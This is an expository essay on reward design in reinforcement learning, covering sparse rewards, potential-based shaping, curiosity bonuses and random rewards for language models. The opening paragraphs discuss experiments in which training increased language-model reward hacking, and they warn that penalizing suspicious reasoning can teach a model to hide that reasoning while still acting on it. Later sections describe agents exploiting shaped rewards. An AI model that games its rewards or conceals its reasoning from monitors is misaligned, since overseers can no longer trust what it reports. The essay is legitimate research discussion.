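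The experiment also differed from ordinary reinforcement learning because the researchers trained the model to imitate a fixed set of answers. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new answers, and a correct grader makes hacks rarer by giving them a low reward. Here the researchers left hacks out of the data, so training never penalized them. They also trained the model with a different prompt from the one that had produced the answers. Azarbal and colleagues say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models hack today. They worry that any training that makes a model reason more about hacking could increase hacking, however well the grader detects it.

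Turner counts the result in favor of his view, since thinking of reward as reinforcing computations led him to suggest the experiment. The result more directly supports the narrower claim that training on a line of written reasoning makes similar reasoning more common. Training may not reinforce the internal computation that produced the reasoning, because an update may instead give the network an easier way to produce the same words. Other researchers had warned before 2022 that models could earn high reward for the wrong reasons.

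The experiment shows that accurate grades alone don't determine what training will do. The labels matched what the researchers wanted from the final answers, and hacking still increased. Judging the reward by the policy it produced would have revealed this, because the change showed up in tests on new problems. A designer who accepts Turner's view might want to grade the reasoning as well, but penalizing suspicious reasoning may teach a model to stop writing it down while still acting on it.

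## Faithful rewards that fail to train an agent

Under the policy standard, a reward function that fails to train an agent is bad, even if it states the task exactly. Defenders of the fidelity standard reply that the reward is fine and the learner needs to be improved. Both sides agree that the learners described so far learn nothing useful while every attempt earns the same reward, because they improve by comparing better outcomes with worse ones.

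### A lock with 20 choices

Suppose an agent has to open a lock by choosing left or right 20 times in the correct order. The reward is 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise, which is exactly what the designer wants. Only one of the $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 possible sequences works, so an agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million tries. Its chance of at least one success in 10,000 episodes is

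$$1-(1-2^{-20})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.0095$$

or about 1%. In the other 99% of training runs, the agent never gets any reward. A Q-learning agent's estimates all stay at 0, and a REINFORCE agent's updates are all zero, so neither policy changes.

One success may not be enough either. REINFORCE would make all 20 correct choices likelier at once, but basic Q-learning raises only the estimate for the last one. To pass that value back one step, the agent has to get the first 19 choices right again, still by luck, which takes about 524,000 more tries. Passing it all the way back to the first choice would bring the total to about two million episodes. (Replaying the successful episode from memory would avoid most of this.)

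Suppose the agent also gets a small reward for each correct choice. Every wrong guess then reveals one right answer, so an agent that remembered which choices were rewarded would open the lock within 21 episodes.

### Groups of answers with no signal

A language model usually starts out much better than random, but the same problem arises on hard prompts. If the model answers a prompt correctly with probability *p*, the chance that all *G* answers in a group get the same reward, and so teach GRPO nothing, is $p^G + (1-p)^G$, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) points out. For groups of eight:

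| Success rate on the prompt | Groups that carry a signal |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 34% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the computation spent on generating answers is wasted. Larger groups help slowly, since the designer would need about 693 answers to that prompt for an even chance of a signal. GRPO gives a rare success a lot of weight (a single correct answer among eight gets an advantage of about 2.65), so the difficulty is getting the first one.

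*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) applied GRPO to problems that a model had failed in all 64 attempts and found little or no improvement.

### Bit flipping

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a task that resembles the lock. An agent starts with a string of bits and a target string. It flips one bit per step and gets −1 on every step until the two strings match. DQN, a standard value learner that uses a neural network, could solve the task with up to 13 bits. With many more bits, the agent practically never reaches the target, so every step earns −1.

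Their method, hindsight experience replay, keeps the reward rule and gets more out of the failures:

1. Run an episode and store every step, with its target and reward.
2. Make a copy in which the target is the string that the agent actually ended on, and recompute the rewards by the same rule. The copy is a success.
3. Train on both versions.

With this change, DQN solved the task with up to 50 bits, where there are about $10^{15}$ possible strings. Relabeling works here because the network receives the target as an input, so it can learn from the relabeled copies to flip whichever bits don't match, whatever the target is. Relabeling wouldn't open the lock, because a failed sequence shows how to open a lock with some other combination, and the agent still doesn't know its own lock's combination.

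Andrychowicz and colleagues also trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target, using a faithful reward given only for success. The standard learner solved none of the three tasks, but with relabeling it solved all of them almost perfectly. (For lifting, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper.) They then tried several rewards based on the object's distance from the target, but none worked, with or without relabeling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, probably because pushing it the wrong way lowered the reward.

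Later papers extended relabeling to other kinds of learners. *Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) applied it to policy-gradient methods, on strings of 8 and 16 bits. *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning* (Vazaios et al., 2025) combined it with the kind of search used in AlphaZero, a game-playing program, and tested it on strings of 50 bits. With too little relabeled data, the agent struggled to learn, and with too much, its training became less stable.

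### Montezuma's Revenge

The video game Montezuma's Revenge has long been a standard test of learning from sparse rewards. *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets up the first room so that the agent earns 100 points for fetching a key, 300 for opening a door and nothing for anything else. If the designer wants a high score, the score is a perfectly faithful reward, but an agent that moves at random rarely scores any points.

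For years, many of the best agents added a bonus for novelty to the score. A well-known agent of this kind from 2018 averaged 8,152 points, and one from 2022 averaged 9,429. Go-Explore, which returned to promising saved states and explored from there, reached 43,791.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, raised this to 196,312. Even their worst run averaged 130,501. Their method first searches for good playthroughs without training a policy:

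1. Many copies of the game run in parallel, each taking mostly random actions for a few steps.
2. The search picks the surviving copy with the highest score, using the novelty of its current state to break ties.
3. Copies that have lost a life restart from that copy's state, and the search continues.

In the second phase, the agent trains on the original game score alone. It starts near the end of a successful playthrough, where it can soon score points, and then from earlier and earlier states. This avoids the problem with the lock, because an agent that starts one choice from the end of the lock succeeds half the time by luck.

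The same method trained a simulated robot hand to use a hammer, open a door and move a ball, with success rates of 95% to 100%. The policies again trained on a reward for success only, but the search also used a one-point bonus for first touching the hammer, the door handle or the ball. The method needs a simulator that can return to any saved state, which a physical robot can't do.

### Necessary steps that earn nothing

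The share of moves that earn a reward can be a misleading measure of how hard the reward is to learn from, as Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) show in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*. Their 5 × 5 grid has 101 possible moves, and only the three that reach the exit earn a reward. They blocked up to four of the unrewarded moves, which raised the rewarded share from 2.97% to as much as 3.09%. An agent exploring at random then reached the exit less often, because the blocked moves had helped it get there. The reward became denser only because the grid changed, so the result doesn't show that adding rewards makes a task harder.

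Molinghen and Lenaerts argue that the difficulty comes from necessary steps that earn no reward, like the first 19 choices in the lock. They tested this in a game where four agents must get past lasers to reach the exits. An agent can block a laser of its own color so that others can cross, but the game rewards only collecting gems and reaching an exit. Two methods designed to discover useful subgoals did no better than an ordinary method. When the researchers added a reward for crossing each laser, designed so that the best policies stayed the same, every method they tested solved the game.

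The timing of rewards also mattered. On a smaller map, the reward for crossing a laser came zero to four steps after the crossing. The total number of rewards stayed the same, but agents learned better policies when the delay was shorter.

### A path through a star

*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies a language model that never gets a correct answer. The model receives a list of the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches, each ten nodes long, and has to write out the path from the center to a given tip. The reward is 1 for the correct path and 0 otherwise. A model that picked a branch at random and followed it to its end without a mistake would be right one time in ten, so a model that never succeeds probably can't even follow a branch to its end.

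They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters using four methods, three of which seemed likely to help when successes are rare:

- a simplified version of GRPO;
- VinePPO, which gives each step of an answer separate credit;
- Progress Rewards, which adds a reward for each step that brings another model closer to solving the task;
- a method that trains the model to get at least one of several attempts right, which should encourage variety.

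All four methods ended with a success rate of zero. On a much easier graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started at a success rate of about 20%, all four learned the task. The starting success rate therefore mattered more than the choice of method.

The denser rewards failed partly because they weren't dense in practice. VinePPO measures how much a step changes the chance of finishing correctly, and it estimates that chance by completing the answer several times. If every completion fails, the estimate is 0 before and after each step, so no step gets any credit. For Progress Rewards, Prakash and Buvanesh also tried helper models that solved the hard graphs 65% and 85% of the time. At least about half of the steps then earned some credit, but the trained model still failed and often repeated characters. They suspect the helpers' way of solving the task was too different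 from the model's own.

With the same reward and the simplest of the four algorithms, the model did learn to solve the hard graphs when half of the training examples were easier graphs with five branches of five nodes. When the easy graphs instead had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and then answer. When the branches were only two nodes long, it learned to look up the answer in the list. In both cases it solved only the easy half of the training set. Mixing in all three kinds of easier graph also worked, so the designer didn't have to know in advance which kind would teach the right skill.

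This was one small model on an artificial task, and Prakash and Buvanesh leave open how far the results extend to mathematics or code.

### Mazes and colored paths

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a video model to solve puzzles by generating videos of the solutions, and compared two tasks with very different starting success rates. In FlowFree, one of the puzzles, the player connects pairs of colored dots with paths that don't overlap. The model first learned to imitate videos of correct solutions, then trained with groups of 16 videos and a reward of 1 for a fully correct solution.

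| | Before | After 1,000 steps of success-only reward | With partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 66.1% | 72.9% | 72.2% |
| FlowFree | 2.4% | 2.5% | 7.9% |

The partial credit for FlowFree came from four checks, such as whether the paths were connected and how much of the grid they filled. It roughly tripled the success rate on FlowFree but gave no advantage on mazes.

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure on FlowFree to a lack of successes to learn from. This is probably right, but the average success rate alone doesn't explain the failure. If every puzzle had a 2.4% chance of success, about 32% of groups would contain at least one correct video, which would be enough to learn from. More likely, the model could already solve a few easy puzzles fairly often and almost never solved the rest. An average success rate can therefore make a reward look more useful than it is.

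### Software bugs

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a failure on a more practical task. The model had 14 billion parameters and was trained on about 280 problems from SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs from open-source software. It ran commands in a sealed environment and received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

In the first run, the model's outputs shrank to about four tokens within 30 steps. Groups with equal rewards leave the model unchanged, so a lack of signal alone can't explain the shrinkage. Verma blames rare, noisy successes combined with an algorithm that did nothing to keep outputs varied.

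Five more versions of the training setup followed. The last ran stably for 146 steps, but the model didn't learn. The average reward was 0.196 at step 16 and 0.181 at the end, and only about 5% of attempts passed any test. By then, Verma had added partial rewards for things like running commands and producing a change to the code. These kept the rewards within a group from all being equal, but they rewarded the model for activity whether or not it was fixing the bug.

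Only the first three runs trained on the faithful reward alone. In the third, the model's outputs stayed varied but the average reward fell. That run also exposed a bias in how the algorithm treated outputs of different lengths, so it wasn't a clean test of the reward either. The last run is better evidence about badly chosen partial credit than about the faithful reward. Verma concludes only that the model solved too few of these bugs for this training setup to work, not that a model of this size can't fix software. Stronger software agents, such as DeepSWE, used more informative feedback, larger and more varied sets of tasks, and models specialized for code.

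### What to fix

Those who judge a reward by its fidelity can point out that many of these failures were fixed without changing the reward. Relabeling solved bit flipping, better exploration solved Montezuma's Revenge, and easier examples solved the star graphs. A designer who had replaced the reward after the first failure would have needlessly given up a correct statement of the task.

Similar remedies exist for mathematics problems. *Cog-DRIFT* rewrote hard problems in formats that the model could answer correctly more often, and what the model learned from these carried over to the original versions. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changes the training objective to give harder prompts more weight. On mazes and school mathematics, the model trained this way produced at least one correct answer on a larger share of prompts than with GRPO, although it still learned nothing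 from prompts where it produced no correct answers.

A denser reward can also be worse than the faithful one it replaces. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained models on 1,758 mathematics problems that the original model mostly failed. One reward came from checking answers against an answer key, and another came from a judge model that gave partial credit for progress without using the key. The judge still gave a signal when all eight answers to a problem were wrong, but training on its scores worked less well than training on the answer key.

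Those who judge a reward by the policies it produces can reply that each remedy needs something the designer may not have. Relabeling needs a goal that the agent can read, the search in Montezuma's Revenge needs a simulator that can return to saved states, and the star graphs needed easier examples that taught the right skill. A designer who has none of these and can't run a million tries at the lock can only change the reward, and gains little from knowing that the original would suit some other learner.

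The two sides disagree less if the reward can change during training. In *AlphaCNOT*, Cossio, Lizzio Bosco and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to rewrite quantum circuits using as few CNOT gates as possible. CNOT gates are operations on two quantum bits and are especially prone to errors. Rewarding only success would have been useless at first, because an untrained agent has almost no chance of completing a circuit, so they began with a reward based on how far each intermediate result was from the solution. This taught the agent to complete circuits, but it could also teach the agent to pursue short-term gains that require extra gates.

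Once the agent could complete circuits, they switched to the success-only reward. The average circuit then became 9% to 15% shorter on hardware layouts that limit which quantum bits can interact, though some of that may have come from the additional training. A fairer comparison used the same number of training steps with and without the switch, on five quantum bits with no such limits. In that comparison, switching reduced the average from 8.35 gates to 8.11, or about 3%.

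## Shaping rewards that speed learning without changing the goal

The circuit-rewriting agent needed a guiding reward early in training and the success-only reward later. Shaping can keep the guidance throughout training. The designer adds a reward for signs of progress, ideally in a form that doesn't change which policies are best. In the wrong form, the agent can earn more from the extra reward than from finishing the task.

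### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, the agent received a reward for driving towards the goal and no penalty for driving away. So it learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal.

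Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give an example with four positions in a row and the goal just past the fourth. Each move along the row gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each forward move, moving forward and then back gives 2 − 1 = 1, so an agent with no time limit can collect more reward by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. Subtracting 3 for each backward move fixes this, because the round trip then gives −2, as it did before the bonus.

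### Why the bonuses cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this remedy into a general rule, the potential-based shaping that reward distances ignore. A move from *s* to *s′* earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode that visits the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted sum of these extra rewards is

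$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Each state in between adds its potential when the agent arrives and subtracts the same amount when it leaves, so only the two ends remain. If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The same holds for an episode that never ends, if $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This is true of any potential, even one that rewards the agent for moving in the wrong direction.

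The conditions are easy to break. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) restates two of them for language-model agents: the shaping must use the same discount factor as the return, and the potential must be zero at the end. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the guarantee does not directly apply if the designer updates the potential along with the policy.

Porteus had found a similar result in 1975, according to the lecture notes *Reward Shaping*. Ng and colleagues added a partial converse, which is that any other extra reward can lead to a worse policy in some environment. For example, suppose there is no discounting and a designer's bonuses add up to 1 more along one route between two states than along another. Potential-based bonuses add up to the same amount on every route, so no potential could produce these. If the other route is better by 0.5 under the original reward, the agent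 now earns more by taking the worse route. The same bonuses would be harmless in an environment where the route with the larger bonus is also the better one, but the designer would have to know that in advance.

### The lock with shaping

The lock from the previous section opens only after 20 correct left-or-right choices. One possible potential is the fraction of the 20 choices that the agent has got right so far, set to zero at the end of the episode. With no discounting, each of the first 19 choices then earns a shaping reward of 0.05 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong. The last step subtracts all the shaping reward the agent has collected.

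| Episode | Shaping, first 19 choices | Shaping, last choice | Reward for opening | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 right | 0.95 | −0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the last one wrong | 0.95 | −0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 of the first 19 right, lock stays shut | 0.50 | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| None right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A Q-learning agent can start learning which choices are right before it has opened the lock, because each update uses the reward from a single step. Even an agent that maximized only its next reward would learn to open the lock. After 19 right choices, the correct last choice earns 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the wrong one earns −0.95. Ordinary Q-learning may keep seeking partial credit after a wrong choice has ruled out opening the lock, until its estimates for earlier steps reflect the loss at the last step. But if the state records only the step and the number of right choices so far, the agent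 has only 210 states to correct.

A policy-gradient learner that scores whole episodes doesn't benefit from the shaping. The total reward is still 0 for a failed episode and 1 for a successful one, so the learner's updates don't change. REINFORCE, as set out at the start, counts only the rewards that follow each action, but it doesn't benefit either. In a failed episode, the rewards from state *s* onwards add up to $-\Phi(s)$ whichever action the agent took there. A baseline equal to the expected return removes this term, and without a baseline the term only adds noise.

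EPIC and STARC give this shaped reward a distance of 0 from the original. The distance would still be 0 if the designer reversed the sign of the potential, so that each right choice reduced the reward by 0.05 and Q-learning began by avoiding those choices. The two versions would score very differently under the policy standard for a Q-learning agent with a limited training budget.

### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

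For Q-learning, shaping with a potential has exactly the same effect as starting from different estimates, as Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved. Suppose one learner starts with the estimates $Q_0(s,a)$ and receives shaping, while another starts with $Q_0(s,a)+\Phi(s)$ and doesn't. After a move from *s* to *s′*, the shaped learner corrects its estimate in proportion to

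$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and the other learner in proportion to

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\big[Q(s',a')+\Phi(s')\big] - \big[Q(s,a)+\Phi(s)\big]$$

The two are equal because $\Phi(s')$ is the same for every action and so can be taken out of the maximum. Given the same experiences, the learners' estimates therefore always differ by $\Phi(s)$. Adding the same number to the estimate for every action in a state doesn't change which action has the highest estimate, so under the usual exploration rules the two learners behave identically.

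This explains how a potential that contains no information about the task can still change how fast an agent learns. With a sparse reward, $\gamma = 0.9$ and estimates that start at 0, a potential of 10 in every state adds 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 to each ordinary move. This encourages exploration, as the small hunger penalty did in Hungry Thirsty. A potential of −10 adds 1 to each move, so the agent tends to repeat whatever it tried first. Wiewiora warns that if estimates start too low, the time needed to reach the goal even once can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If they start high, it grows only polynomially, at least in environments without randomness.

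The ideal potential is the best return available from each state, usually written $V^*(s)$. With this choice, the best action in each state has an average shaped reward of 0 and every worse action has a negative average, so the agent only needs to look one step ahead. A designer who knew $V^*$ would already have solved most of the problem, but a rough estimate can also help. Ng and colleagues tested rough estimates on a grid where each attempted move succeeded 80% of the time and otherwise went in a random direction. They set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8, and also tried half that amount. They reported that potentials of this kind substantially reduced learning time.

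Wiewiora's result supports the fidelity side. Knox and colleagues count a separate shaping reward as part of the solution, and for tabular Q-learning the designer can move the potential out of the reward and into the learner's starting estimates. Niekum (2010) makes a similar distinction in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*. He says that shaping leaves the problem unchanged and that the learner can eventually unlearn it, whereas his own method searches for rewards that define a new, easier problem with a closely related solution. A defender of the policy standard can accept all of this and still point out that someone has to choose the potential, and that the theorem doesn't show which one to choose.

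### How much shaping can save

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) analyzed how much a good hint can speed up learning. Their hint is a rough estimate $\tilde V(s)$ of the best return from each state, accurate enough that $V^*(s) \le \beta\tilde V(s)$ for some number $\beta$. They use it to cap the learner's value estimates at $\beta\tilde V(s)$ and to shrink its exploration bonus where $\tilde V(s)$ is low, rather than adding the hint to the reward as a potential.

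If the cap shows that an action can't match the best one, the learner soon stops taking that action. It then also stops visiting any states that it could reach only through such actions. Suppose that $S_{\text{rem}}$ states remain, with *A* actions in each and *H* steps per episode. Leaving out logarithms, the main term in the bound on the total return lost over *T* episodes of learning is

$$H\,\beta\,\tilde V_{\max}\sqrt{S_{\text{rem}}\,A\,T}$$

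where $\tilde V_{\max}$ is the largest value in the hint. Dividing by *T* gives an average loss per episode that shrinks with $\sqrt{S_{\text{rem}}/T}$. In a maze where the hint rules out half the states, this term therefore reaches the same average loss in half as many episodes. The saving can be far larger. If each state of the lock is the sequence of choices so far, a perfect hint leaves 20 states out of about a million.

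Gupta and colleagues tested the method in small mazes, with hints they made by multiplying the true values by random factors. The method learned with less total loss than the same algorithm without hints. The gain was much smaller in a single corridor, where there was little to rule out, than in a maze where the agent started in the middle and the goal lay on one side. Very inaccurate hints slowed learning, especially in corridors with only a few paths to the goal. These hints came from the known solution, so the experiments don't show how well a designer's guesses would work. Gupta and colleagues say that practitioners rarely use potential-based shaping. Most write bonuses from their knowledge of the task and accept that these may change the best policy.

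### Language models on long tasks

GRPO in its basic form compares the total rewards of whole attempts, so, like the policy-gradient learner at the lock, it can't use shaping that cancels by the end to tell one failed attempt from another. If the designer left the final potential in place, an attempt with 12 right choices would total 0.6 and one with 8 would total 0.4, so the learner could tell them apart. This is harmless for the lock, because the policy that opens it also gets the most choices right, but the theorem no longer guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same.

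Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *Tev*, made this change deliberately. They trained language models on long computer tasks, such as rebuilding a sales database from damaged files. The program that generates each task also knows the correct intermediate results, so it can score the model's files after every turn. This progress score $\Phi$ runs from 0 to 1, and an attempt that ends in state $s_T$ earns

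$$R = \mathbb{1}[\text{pass}] + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

In one group of eight attempts at a database task, none passed. Two submitted incomplete work, five ran out of room for more text, and one built the whole database but never submitted it. A success-only reward gives all eight a 0, but the progress score distinguishes between them.

Any attempt that passes earns 1.25, more than any failed attempt can, but a policy that passes less often can still have a higher average reward. A policy that passes 10% of the time and otherwise makes no progress averages 0.125, while one that never passes but always gets 60% of the way averages 0.15. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen.

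The comparison used a model with 9 billion parameters and the computing and mathematics tasks from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam. The model's average score was 0.25 before training, 0.25 after training with the success-only reward and 0.29 after training with the progress reward. Each training step took about half as much computing time with the progress reward as with the success-only reward. The effect on finished tasks was less clear. The share solved in a single attempt was 6% with the success-only reward and 7% with the progress reward. The share solved at least once in five attempts rose from 6% to 11%, a difference of one task on this small benchmark.

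Hu and colleagues also tried using the progress score itself as the reward on every turn, instead of the change in the score. The average score was again 0.29, but more attempts ran out of room before the model submitted anything. Like the circling bicycle, the model could keep collecting reward without finishing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same problem in reward functions written by language models, where a bonus repeated at every step can favor longer episodes.

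Some papers still claim the 1999 guarantee for rewards of this kind. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) presents a proof that its shaping leaves the best policies unchanged under GRPO, but in its derivation the extra rewards add up to a bonus for the quality of the finished reasoning. The theorem requires that bonus to be zero at the end, and it isn't. Two correct answers can therefore earn different total rewards, so a policy that was among the best before shaping may not be afterwards.

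Another approach uses potentials to assign credit to single actions. In *PGPO*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe a household robot in a text game that must heat a mug and put it in a cabinet. In one failed attempt, the agent correctly opens the cabinet and then wanders off, and methods based on the final outcome penalize both actions equally. Zheng and colleagues set the potential of each state to the average return of all the attempts in the group that passed through it. An action gets credit if it leads to a state with a higher potential, even if the attempt later fails. They add this credit to the learner's advantages, not to the reward, and they claim no guarantee about the best policies.

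With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the extra credit raised success in this game from 89.7% to 93.0% on familiar kinds of tasks and from 83.7% to 88.7% on unfamiliar ones. A competing method did slightly better on the unfamiliar tasks, with 90.2%. The potentials come from the group's own successes, so if every attempt fails, every potential is 0 and no action gets credit. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025), which gives failed attempts partial credit for code that resembles the code in successful ones, also gives none when the whole group fails. Neither method would help a model open the lock for the first time, because information about which early choices are right would have to come from outside the group, as it does in the tasks that Hu and colleagues built.

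## Curiosity bonuses and random rewards that produce competent behavior

A good shaping potential, such as the distance to a goal, depends on the task, but some rewards contain no information about the task and still train competent policies. Agents rewarded only for surprise have learned to play video games, and a language model rewarded by coin flips has improved on a mathematics test. These rewards fail the fidelity standard but can do well by the policy standard, which raises the question of how much we can infer about a reward from a good policy it trained.

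### Rewarding surprise

A common curiosity bonus pays the agent for events it failed to predict:

1. A network $\phi$ turns each screen $x_t$ of a game into a list of numbers, called features.
2. A second network *f* takes the current screen and the agent's action $a_t$, and predicts the features of the next screen.
3. The reward is the squared error of the prediction:

$$r_t = \lVert f(x_t,a_t) - \phi(x_{t+1})\rVert^2$$

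4. The second network trains on what the agent sees, so familiar events become predictable and stop earning much.

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, trained agents on this curiosity reward alone in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. They used the game score only to grade the agents. They also hid the end of each episode from the agents, because it can reveal the task. In Breakout, for example, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a reward of 1 for every step survived is enough to train a high-scoring agent.

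In 70% to 75% of the Atari games, depending on the features, the curious agents outscored an agent that acted at random. Random play is a weak baseline, but in some games the curious agents scored about as well as agents trained on the score itself. In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once reached 11 different levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, their rallies eventually grew so long that the game software malfunctioned.

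The choice of features mattered greatly. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere, probably because small, irrelevant details dominated the errors. Features from a network with random, frozen weights worked surprisingly well, since they never changed and so were easier to learn to predict. Burda and colleagues also trained a network to infer which action led from one screen to the next, which favors features that the agent can control. These learned features beat the random ones in 55% of the Atari games. They also transferred better to new Mario levels, including one with a different color scheme.

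### Why surprise led to high scores

In Breakout, every brick the agent hits makes the remaining pattern less familiar. Running out of lives brings back the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore keeps the ball in play and scores points along the way. In many other games, dying sends the player back to the familiar start, so a curious agent learns to stay alive.

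Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity bonuses produce competent play partly because designers arrange their games so that players who make progress keep seeing new things. If so, the environment explains much of the agent's success. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random play. On a real road, where the goal is an uneventful trip, rewarding surprise could easily encourage bad driving.

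The effect of a curiosity bonus depends heavily on the environment. Burda and colleagues trained agents in a maze with nine rooms. An agent rewarded only for reaching the goal never found it, which is the usual failure with a sparse reward. With a curiosity bonus added, the agent usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that switched the television to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably after much longer training.

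The television is a problem because no agent can learn to predict it. Suppose it has eight equally likely channels and the reward is the surprisal $-\log p$, where *p* is the probability the agent's model gave to what happened. Even an agent with a perfect model earns $\log 8 \approx 2.1$ for every change of channel, forever, while it earns nothing for walking down a familiar corridor. Rewarding squared prediction error has the same flaw, because no single prediction can match eight different pictures.

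### Random network distillation

Two months later, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, replaced the prediction problem with one that always has a definite answer. They set up a target network *f* with random weights that never change, and trained a second network $\hat f$ to copy its output on the screens the agent had visited. The bonus for a screen *x* is the copying error:

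$$i(x) = \lVert \hat f(x) - f(x)\rVert^2$$

The error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as the agent revisits them. The agent no longer has to predict what happens next, so a random change of channel doesn't by itself cause a large error. Once $\hat f$ has learned the pictures on all eight channels, the television stops producing a bonus. In principle, $\hat f$ could learn to copy *f* perfectly everywhere, which would remove the bonus even on unfamiliar screens. To check whether this happens, Burda and colleagues trained $\hat f$ on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of another digit. The error on new images of the other digit was high when training had included few examples of it, and fell as that number rose.

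They then trained agents on the bonus alone in Montezuma's Revenge, where random play almost never scores. The agents consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one found 21. Opening new rooms requires keys, which also earn points, and in the best setting four runs out of five reached a score of 6,700 at some point. The bonus for picking up the same key shrinks with repetition, so the agents didn't keep scoring that well, and a designer who wanted a reliably high score would still have to reward the score.

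Researchers have kept refining these bonuses. The 2025 paper *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* samples the target's output from a normal distribution to make the bonus more consistent. But Mhammedi and Cohan's higher-scoring method uses novelty only to guide the search for good playthroughs, so curiosity is part of how the learner explores, and the reward stays faithful to the designer's utility.

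### Coin flips as a reward

A curiosity bonus at least depends on what the agent does. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried rewards that didn't. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open language model specialized for mathematics, with GRPO and 16 answers per problem. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems. They compared five rewards, each paying 1 or 0:

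| Reward | What earned a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer in 64 tries | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Only the coin flip contains no information about which answers are good. The wrong-answer reward contains some because a common wrong answer may be close to the right one and follow from mostly sound reasoning. The format reward does too, because a box helps the grader find the answer, which it couldn't do in about a fifth of the model's responses before training.

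The results depended heavily on the model. Llama and OLMo models generally gained little from the random, wrong-answer and format rewards, and some got worse. The results also depended on the test. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder mathematics contest, random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy by 10.2 points, while ground-truth rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, written after the model's training cutoff, every reward except ground truth changed accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Each contest has only 30 problems, so the smallest of these differences mean little.

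### Why a random reward should teach nothing

On average, a random reward gives the policy no push in any direction. Let *x* be a problem, $y_i$ one of the model's answers and $A_i$ its advantage. If the reward doesn't depend on the answer, the two factors in the policy-gradient update are independent, and the average of their product is the product of their averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}[A_i]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\big] = 0$$

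The advantages in a GRPO group add up to zero, and coin-flip rewards don't depend on the answer, so each answer's average advantage is zero. The second factor, the average gradient of an answer's log-probability, is also zero, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 and so can't all rise together.

For example, suppose a group contains one right answer and one wrong one, and a coin flip decides each answer's reward. Half the time, the two flips agree and nothing changes. A quarter of the time, only the right answer is rewarded and becomes likelier, and in the remaining quarter the same happens to the wrong answer. Random rewards don't favor right answers even if the model is usually right. When 70% of its answers are correct, about 70% of the rewarded answers are correct, but so are about 70% of the penalized ones.

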